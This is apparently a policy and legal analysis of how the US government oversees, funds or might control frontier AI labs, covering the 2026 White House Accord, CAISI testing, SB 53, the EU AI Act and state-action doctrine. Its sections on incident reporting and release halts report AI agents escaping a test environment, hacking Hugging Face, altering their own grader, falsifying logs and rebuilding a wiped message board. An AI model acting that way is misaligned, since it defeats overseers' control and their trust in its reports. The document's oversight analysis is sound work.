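Estimates from the early 2000s put Fannie Mae's interest rate advantage at around 0.4 percentage points, or $400 million a year on $100 billion of debt. AI companies could gain far more. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, sold bonds in 2025 that paid about 9 percent when the US government was paying about 4. A full guarantee on $100 billion of such debt could save up to $5 billion a year.

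Fannie Mae borrowed cheaply and grew very large while keeping little capital to absorb losses. After house prices collapsed, its regulator took control in September 2008 and assumed the powers of its directors and shareholders. The Treasury promised to cover Fannie Mae's losses and received the right to buy 79.9 percent of its common stock for almost nothing. Fannie Mae eventually drew about $120 billion, and from 2012 the Treasury took nearly all its profits. It was still under government control at the end of 2025.

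An AI lab could follow part of Fannie Mae's path, with cheap credit leading to heavy borrowing and then to a rescue on the government's terms. But the labs lack the federal charter, tax privileges and Treasury credit line that gave Fannie Mae's investors reasons to expect a rescue. They have also raised much of their money by selling shares, and shareholders can lose everything without setting off a chain of unpaid debts.

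Homeowners pay their mortgages for decades, but a frontier model can lose most of its commercial value within a year or two. A government that rescued a lab might therefore have to keep paying for new models to protect what it had already spent. The legal position also differs. Weeks before the government took over Fannie Mae, Congress had passed a law that let officials run the company. No such law exists for AI labs, so a failed lab would probably go through ordinary bankruptcy, where its weights could be sold to pay creditors.

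Kalash proposes settling these questions before any public support begins. Labs would accept that the government will not automatically rescue them, promise to keep essential public services running, and deposit safety documents with a third party. These terms would help officials manage a failure, but they might not convince lenders that a rescue is uncertain. Fannie Mae's lenders ignored a written statement on its bonds that the government did not guarantee them.

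### Critical infrastructure and public utilities

People often describe AI as national infrastructure, a phrase that could have two very different legal meanings. One is critical infrastructure, which US law defines as anything so vital that losing it would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A 2024 presidential memorandum lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy and information technology. AI has no sector of its own, although large data centers arguably belong under information technology. Britain has explicitly designated data centers as critical infrastructure.

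A president could add AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors without Congress, but this would change little by itself. The designation mainly brings security advice and information sharing, and it doesn't entitle a company to a government rescue. Binding duties require a statute, such as the 2022 law that directs the government's cybersecurity agency to require companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours.

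Making a lab a public utility would change much more. A legislature would have to define the service and give a regulator power over it. A utility normally has to serve every customer on fair terms, and the regulator sets its prices to bring in a fixed amount of revenue:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{operating costs} + \text{depreciation} + r \times B$$

Here $B$ is the value of the company's plant and equipment, and $r$ is the rate of profit that the regulator allows. The formula works reasonably well for power lines that last 40 years. For a lab, the regulator would have to decide how much a training run was worth after a rival had released a better model. The formula also rewards a company for owning more equipment, an incentive that labs already racing to build data centers don't need.

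A utility's duty to serve everyone would also cause problems for frontier labs. Anthropic would have needed the regulator's permission to withhold Mythos from most customers and to limit military use of its models. No US regulator appears to treat a frontier lab as a utility today.

Utility regulators already affect labs through the labs' electricity supply. Kentucky's commission must approve the power agreement for the Paducah campus even though the land is federal. States have traditionally controlled how large customers connect to the grid, but in October 2025 the Energy Department asked federal regulators to write common rules. Lehane welcomed the request, since a lab would rather persuade one federal regulator than regulators in fifty states.

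### Local voters' veto

Cities and counties can stop a data center that Washington wants. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reported that the industry lost 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution.

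Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts and five others approved outright bans. OpenAI's planned campus near Portsmouth would use more than 300 times the 25-megawatt limit. Voters in Piqua also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data center. Some measures in other states, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

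Voters can also withhold local money. In April 2026, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote on tax increment districts above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). These districts let a city pay for a project's roads and pipes with the extra property tax the project will bring in. According to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026), Port Washington already hosts a data center project that Trump supports. The new rule covers only future districts.

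Building on federal land can avoid some of this opposition. The Oak Ridge request to developers stated that local zoning doesn't apply to federal property within the city, and overcoming local resistance is one of the administration's reasons for using such land, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). But the Portsmouth campus also covers private land, and its power plants and transmission lines will need permits.

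States can block far more data centers than towns can. In September, Texas governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, campaigned for a moratorium until Texas passes new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Sites under construction in the state include a large Stargate campus and a 6,400-megawatt project meant mostly for Anthropic. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers have about 45 percent of planned US capacity.

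## Supervision by agreement and by statute

Local voters can stop a lab from building a data center, but they have no say in how it tests models it trains elsewhere. A government can influence this testing without owning the lab by negotiating with it or passing a law. In 2026 the White House negotiated a safety pact and voluntary testing before release. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that carry fines.

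### The Accord's four layers

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of commitments, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman; Sam Altman was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

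Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
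3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, but their outside auditors check the accounts against standards the banks didn't write. Under the Accord, an AI auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended." The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The quoted text also doesn't specify what the auditor may see, who pays for the audit, or whether the public will learn the result.

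The effect of the fourth layer will vary by company. OpenAI already has a safety committee that can stop a release. At SpaceX, Musk elects most of the board, so members of an independent committee would keep their seats only as long as he wanted them to.

### The deadlines and the task force

The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

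| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

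For the last item, the White House says the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The order of the steps is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply, and the board committee may meet on the day those standards are due. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

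Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. During Trump's first term, Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has to discuss its safety controls with an official who helped exclude it from military work.

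The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science and technology council for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its role in the Accord so far has been to bring the companies together and get dates from them, and it has announced no penalty for missing them.

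### What the government means by "super intelligence"

The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while AI developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term in their official communications. For now, the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, such as a bank's fraud filter.

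The executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" did not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, according to the law firm Wiley (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Wiley warns that federal documents could end up using different terms from state laws and company compliance programs. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). In early December, some agencies were still saying "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The change has little effect on the Accord because its commitments refer to frontier models, not to super intelligence in general.

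### Does the Accord bind anyone?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that it includes no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. It would also be hard to enforce as a contract, because a contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and the government appears to have promised the companies nothing.

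A company can still face legal action for breaking a public promise. Federal and state consumer laws forbid deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of violating an earlier settlement over such promises. A lab that advertised an independent safety audit and never had one could face a similar case.

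Securities law is narrower. Shareholders who sue for fraud generally have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, that the statement mattered to investors, and that they lost money because of it. The SEC can sue without proving that anyone lost money. Five of the six signers are listed companies or belong to one. The sixth, OpenAI, isn't listed, but the fraud rules also cover private share sales.

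Under both kinds of law, the companies' announcements around the deadlines will probably matter more than their signatures. A promise to do something later is false only if the company never meant to do it, which is hard to prove. A claim about the present, such as "We have hired an independent auditor," is easier to check because a court can compare it with the auditor's contract. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they say to Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

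An administration that presents the Accord as a success may not want to sue the companies that signed it. State attorneys general can sue without its permission, and California has already accused OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. But they can't use consumer law to make a company hire a better auditor than the one it promised.

The signers' allies and critics disagree about whether more is needed. David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the pact only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks argues that existing law would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done, a serious weakness if the damage could be a pandemic. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed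 outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That would close one of the Accord's largest gaps, because a lab can ignore a critical report that only its board has read.

On the day of the signing, the Senate blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The November elections made new attempts at legislation more likely. WilmerHale counts 256 Democrats in the next House and 55 in the next Senate, with a few races undecided. Those majorities could hold hearings and subpoena documents from the labs. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A mandatory-review law would therefore need Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature.

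### What a developer can refuse CAISI

CAISI, the government body that tests frontier models, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It can measure, for example, how well a model finds security flaws, and it shares its findings with the developer. The administration has since renamed it twice. WilmerHale gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and expects Congress to ask how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence.

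Trump's June 2026 order kept early testing voluntary. It asks for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A developer can legally decline to take part. It can also offer a model for testing and then release it against the testers' advice, because CAISI has no power to delay a release or order fixes.

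Commerce, CAISI's parent department, may still respond to a refusal with export controls. Cooperating is also risky, because officials who find a dangerous ability in a model can use the finding to justify restricting it. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether a voluntary system will work when companies are unsure what they gain and lose by joining.

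Outsiders can't easily judge this bargain. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from AI policy advocates, urged Trump on September 9 to publish the framework for these reviews and objected to a "confidential process" that gives the government priority access. A full account of a model's hacking ability could help criminals, which is a good reason to withhold test results but a poor one to hide the rules on who gets access, for how long, and what they may do with the model.

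### Laws with penalties

Two American states and the European Union have put duties on frontier developers into law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Much the same group | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
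| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test models, reduce serious risks and secure the models against theft |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
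| Power over releases | None | None | The European Commission can seek a model's restriction or withdrawal |

SB 53 makes a lab's own safety promises enforceable, which the Accord doesn't do. A large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. The developer also can't make materially false statements about its compliance. It can still weaken the framework, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

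Each new model's report must also describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A lab that used none can comply by saying so. California went further in September 2026, when it became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International. Such standards could give auditors under the Accord a firmer basis for their work than a company's own intentions.

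SB 53's reporting duty is narrower than it looks. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. That might qualify, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the test wasn't designed to elicit it. A lawyer could argue either side, which is a flaw in a rule meant to warn the state early.

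A European fine of 3 percent would be €600 million for a lab with €20 billion in annual sales, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and it can fine providers that refuse. Of the three laws, the European one comes closest to giving a regulator the power to halt a release. But it covers only the EU market, so a lab could comply by withholding the model there and selling it elsewhere.

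Labs can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta has since promised the White House that it would use an outside auditor, perhaps because the Accord carries no fine.

All three laws use computing power to decide which models matter most. Computing power is easy to measure, but a lab that trains more efficiently could build a leading model below the American threshold. The EU's lower threshold catches more models, and the Commission can add others because of what they can do.

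Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, a step known as preemption. An executive order can't do that alone. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his aides to draft legislation that would override many of them. The White House (2026) then proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, which Congress had not enacted by July. No federal law appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act since. If Congress overrode them without adding federal duties, the Accord would become the main American safeguard written for frontier models, backed only by general consumer and securities law.

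### Who can stop a release?

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop the action in time to change the result. The people who hold this power must also answer for failing to use it. By this definition, an auditor who can only write a report doesn't control anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask labs to say who inside the company can say no, and what an outsider who disagrees can do. A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a way to stop the action that somebody has used or tested.

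Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in labs adopting such reviews. Their distinction between an evaluator and a supervisor is still useful because it shows what the labs' promises of September 2026 lacked. That month, Amodei argued that the industry should slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but said the details needed work.

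Employee-level access would be a big improvement on the Accord, which doesn't specify how much access the auditor gets. An evaluator inside the company could see training problems and internal arguments that never appear in published reports. Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three advantages these evaluators lack. A bank can't stop its supervisors' pay, the supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and they can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend.

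OpenAI is a good lab to apply the paper's questions to, because its agreement with California shows more about who can stop a release than most labs have disclosed.

| | Can warn | Can see | Can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety staff | Yes, with legal protection for reporting grave dangers | What their jobs require | No |
| Altman or his delegate | Yes | Everything | Yes |
| The Foundation's safety committee | Yes | What the company supplies or the committee requests | Yes, for a release |
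| The Accord's outside auditor | Yes | Not specified | No |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | As much as an employee, if OpenAI keeps its promise | No |
| CAISI | Yes | The models OpenAI submits | No |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Quarterly briefings, and records by subpoena | Only by persuading a judge |
| European Commission | Yes | Documents and models it demands | In the EU, backed by fines |

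OpenAI does fairly well on supervising releases, because a named person, safety committee chair Zico Kolter, can block them, and the committee has already asked for delays. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that no lab has described who outside the company can stop anything. Whether that is true of OpenAI depends on whether a committee of its nonprofit parent counts as outside. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. By that test, the committee seems to be part of OpenAI, since its members sit on a board that mostly overlaps with the company's.

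The committee's power over releases would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. Engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026, but OpenAI didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. After staff wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had people who could halt the tests, but the warnings didn't lead anyone to do so in time.

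Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outside supervisor the power to stop training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. The last power comes closest to covering the July attack, but OpenAI believed its agents were inside such an environment. A supervisor would have needed the authority to suspend the tests when the first suspicious traffic appeared. The paper also proposes that all the labs pay into a shared fund for these supervisors, so that no lab could punish its own supervisor by cutting the budget.

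There are good arguments against giving outsiders the power to halt a lab's work. A mistaken halt could delay a lab by months while its competitors kept going, and the supervisor would depend on the lab's own experts to interpret what it saw. A lab could also withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. The paper accepts these points and suggests that the power take effect only after enough labs have signed, and that a law eventually replace the contract. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also break competition law unless a government approved it.

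Overseers may not use the powers they have. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper therefore asks labs to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, as well as the times someone stopped a model. It also asks them to publish how long they took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. A lab could publish those figures now without giving outsiders any new power, and they would show whether its checks were falling behind.

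## When the law treats a lab as part of the state

OpenAI can close a customer's ChatGPT account over a political message without violating the First Amendment, but a federal agency running the same chatbot probably couldn't. The free speech clause limits the government and protects private parties, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019).

A lab that counted as part of the government would also have to respect due process, which usually means warning people and hearing their side before taking away something they have a legal right to. That wouldn't help every banned user, because someone who loses access to a free chatbot may have had no legal right to it. Federal agencies must also answer requests for their records, which private companies generally don't have to do.

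A private lab, though, has rights that an agency lacks. Anthropic won its retaliation ruling against the Pentagon because the First Amendment protects a private company's speech. In a brief in that case, FIRE (2026), a free speech group, argued that the amendment also protects the safeguards Anthropic designs into Claude. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) suggests another claim based on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Colorado couldn't force a web designer to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. An agency running Claude could make none of these arguments against the president. A takeover would therefore remove the lab's constitutional protection against the government, while giving users such protection against the lab.

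### When a corporation belongs to the government

Congress created the passenger railroad Amtrak in 1970 and declared in the statute that it was not a government agency. The Supreme Court examined that declaration in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.*, 513 U.S. 374 (1995). Michael Lebron had signed a contract to display a photomontage attacking the Coors beer company's conservative politics on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. Amtrak refused to show it, and Lebron sued.

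The Supreme Court held that Amtrak had to obey the First Amendment. A corporation is part of the government for this purpose if a special law created it to serve public goals and the government keeps permanent power to choose most of its directors. Congress can exempt such a corporation from ordinary statutes but not from the Constitution, even by calling it private.

Twenty years later, freight railroads challenged a law that let Amtrak help write punctuality standards affecting their tracks. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court looked at who controlled Amtrak in practice. The president appointed seven of its nine directors, and the transportation secretary held another seat. The government owned most of Amtrak's stock and had given it more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years, and Congress required it to run particular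 routes. The Court concluded that Amtrak acted as a governmental entity when it helped write the standards.

None of the leading American labs comes close to this. Their founders set them up under ordinary corporate law, and no official can appoint most of their directors. It is less clear what would happen if the government bought permanent control of an existing lab, because the *Lebron* test refers to corporations that the government "creates." *The Shareholder President* (Strada, 2025) describes an earlier purchase of an existing company, in which the government became the sole shareholder of the Panama Railroad Company after Congress authorized the purchase in 1902. A court might see little difference between creating a company for public ends and buying one for the same ends.

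The word "permanent" could matter more. Congress chartered Fannie Mae, and the government has controlled it since 2008. Yet in 2017, after almost nine years of government control, the D.C. Circuit held that Fannie Mae was still private under the Constitution because that control was temporary.

### When a private company's conduct counts as the state's

A company can remain private while a court treats one of its actions as the government's. FindLaw's *First Amendment State Action Doctrine* lists three situations in which the Constitution can apply to a private company: the company performs a traditional and exclusive public function, the state requires it to act, or the company and the state act together. The Constitution can also apply to companies that the state sets up for its own purposes, such as Amtrak.

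The public-function test is very hard to meet. In *Halleck*, the city had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public access television channels. Two producers said the nonprofit had suspended them for a film criticizing it. The Court ruled five to four that the nonprofit was private because governments have never been the only ones to provide a forum for speech. A government license, contract or monopoly would not have changed that by itself, according to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). *The Oklahoma Bar Journal April 2025* (2025) points out an oddity in the test: once a private company performs a function, the function no longer looks exclusively public.

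Private companies have trained and sold frontier models from the start, so a lab would almost certainly fail this test even if everyone came to depend on its models. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about electricity in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974). In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also refused to treat YouTube as a state actor.

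*Jackson* is also the most useful case on government approval. A Pennsylvania power company cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in a dispute over unpaid bills, and she argued that she should have had notice and a hearing first. The company had filed its disconnection rule with a state commission, and the rule took effect after 60 days because the commission didn't object. The Court said that such approval did not make the company's choice an act of the state. The result might have been different if the commission had "put its own weight on the side of the proposed practice by ordering it."

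The classic case on joint action concerned a restaurant that refused to serve Black customers in a building owned by a Delaware parking authority. In 1961 the Court held that the authority and the restaurant depended on each other so closely that the Constitution applied to the restaurant. OpenAI's planned data center in Ohio will stand partly on leased federal land, which a plaintiff could use to argue that the company has a similar tie to the government. But the restaurant turned people away at the public building, while a decision about a ChatGPT account has little to do with where the computers are. Later courts have also read the restaurant case narrowly.

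Most of these cases involved states, but the same analysis applies to the federal government, as Open Casebook explains. Remedies may be more limited against a federal contractor, however. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to let a man seek damages for a constitutional violation from a private company running a federal halfway house. Someone who proved that a lab had acted for the federal government might therefore get a court order but no money.

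### The tests applied to four labs

No court appears to have decided whether a frontier lab is a state actor. The table applies the existing cases to four possible labs.

| The lab | Settled | Arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Has a defense contract | The contract alone doesn't make it a state actor | Work it carries out jointly with officials |
| Has a government shareholder with 5% and no votes | The stake doesn't make it a state actor | Particular decisions that officials force on it |
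| Needs officials to approve its release dates | Permission to follow its own plan isn't state action | Requests that work like orders |
| Is seized and run by an agency | The agency must obey the Constitution | The status of a company that survives under temporary control |

Selling Claude or ChatGPT to the Pentagon leaves a lab's consumer business entirely private, but some kinds of government work could make the lab a state actor when it does that work. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court treated a private doctor at a state prison as a state actor because the state had delegated to him its constitutional duty to care for prisoners. A lab might come close to this if its engineers worked inside an intelligence agency and helped choose which Americans' messages to search. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, could then apply to the engineers' work as well as the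 agency's. Reports about Anthropic's engineers at the NSA have concerned Chinese networks, not searches of Americans' messages.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) raises a similar question outside the military, asking whether automated systems engage in state action when they decide who gets public benefits without meaningful human oversight. The agency's decisions should count as state action, since it can't escape due process by letting software make them. Whether the lab is also responsible as a state actor is harder to say. If it only licensed a general model, the decision was the agency's, but if its staff also wrote the eligibility rules and ran the system, a claimant would have a better argument that the lab and the agency acted together.

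A nonvoting stake of 5 percent, the size reported in OpenAI's talks, would fail every part of the *Lebron* test. Intel's larger deal gave the government only "passive ownership," according to the company announcement quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *When Washington Buys Intel, It Owns You Too*. Even Senator Sanders's bill would give the government only half the votes in an AI company, just short of what it would need to guarantee itself a majority of the directors.

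State-actor law leaves out much of what makes government shareholding risky. Strada imagines a president who claims a company's rising stock price as a political success and orders the Securities and Exchange Commission to drop an investigation that might lower it. The president can enforce the order by threatening to fire the commission's chairman. That would be an abuse of power, but it wouldn't make the company a state actor, because the doctrine depends on who made the company's decisions. The abuse would count toward state action only if the president also told the company what to do.

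Under *Jackson*, a lab that chooses a release date and gets permission is still acting for itself. The voluntary testing under President Trump's June order leaves even more of the choice to the lab. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* describes a compulsory order, the June export directive to Anthropic, in which the government itself chose to exclude people by nationality. A constitutional challenge to that choice should therefore target the Commerce Department. A claim against Anthropic would be harder, because the Ninth Circuit held in 1999 that obeying a legal requirement usually isn't enough to make a private company liable as a state actor.

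A government request falls between permission and an order. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, while officials insisted it was free to release the model. A user who wanted to prove otherwise would need evidence of what officials had said. In 2024, people who accused the Biden administration of pressuring social media companies to remove their posts lost in the Supreme Court, largely because they couldn't connect particular removals to particular pressure. The problem could be worse with AI releases because, according to Axios reporting relayed by Techdirt, the White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models.

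An agency that seized a lab and ran it directly would have to obey the Constitution in everything the lab did. It could still decide at least some of what the model said, because the government may express its own views, but it couldn't ban users for the views they expressed.

If the government seized a lab, it might leave the managers in place. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running them on behalf of the United States. A lab's chief executive who followed a similar order would be carrying out government decisions. If the job became permanent, the executive might also need a formal appointment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* explains that the Constitution's appointment rules cover anyone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority.

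A president could use the 2017 Fannie Mae ruling to get around some of these limits. The government could leave the lab in existence as a company, put an official in charge and describe the arrangement as temporary. Officials would then control the lab, but the Constitution might not bind it. I doubt that a court would accept this if officials were using the lab to censor people, since the Fannie Mae case was about an employment dispute, but the ruling would be the government's best precedent.

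### What a records request can reach

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) defines an agency separately from the constitutional tests, and its definition includes government corporations and government-controlled corporations. Congress applied the act to Amtrak in any year when Amtrak receives a federal subsidy, which as of 2015 had been every year. The act would cover a lab run by an agency but not the first three labs in the table.

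A private lab's information can still become public through the government. If OpenAI sends test results to CAISI, the copy CAISI keeps is an agency record, and anyone can ask for it. CAISI could refuse to release trade secrets or classified material, and those categories would cover much of what people most want to know about a frontier model.

Federal funding alone doesn't make a private organization's data available under FOIA. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the public couldn't use FOIA to get data from a privately run, federally funded medical study, because the funding agency had never obtained the data. The rule gives a lab a reason to let government testers view sensitive results on the lab's computers without taking copies. The testers may learn just as much, but journalists and researchers will have fewer records to request.

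### Can a lab share the government's immunity?

The government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. Contractors have long tried to claim some of that protection, and the Supreme Court ruled against them twice in 2026.

The older defense comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). A contractor building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away part of a family's land. The Court held that the contractor wasn't liable because it had done only what the government had validly authorized. GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centers, tried to use this defense against detainees in Colorado who had sued over work that paid $1 a day. The trial judge rejected the defense, finding that the government hadn't explicitly required GEO's labor policies. GEO tried to appeal immediately, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it couldn't, because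 *Yearsley* provides "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit," as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) reports.

This would affect the cost of a lab's case as much as its result. A company with immunity from suit can get out of a case early, but one with only a defense may have to hand over internal emails and safety tests, and go through a trial, before an appeals court considers whether the defense applies. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) suggests that the reasoning could extend to other contractor defenses.

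The most important of those is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, as the military's contract required. *Boyle* protects a supplier from state-law claims over a design if three things are true:

1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

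In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided in April, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this into a general wartime immunity. A Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor at an American base in Afghanistan had killed five people with a suicide bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured while confronting him, sued the main contractor, Fluor, for poor supervision. The Court let the suit continue by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct Hencely complained about. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that a jury could end up judging the military's security decisions.

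These rulings leave AI labs with less protection than they might expect. *Hencely* repeats *Boyle*'s point that the defense generally doesn't cover a "stock model," a product the supplier already sells. It also compares Fluor's contract to an order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling power but not how to build the machine. An all-lawful-uses clause is similar, since it covers what the military may do with a model and leaves the design to the lab. A lab that accepts such a clause gives up control over how the military uses the model without gaining much protection if the model fails.

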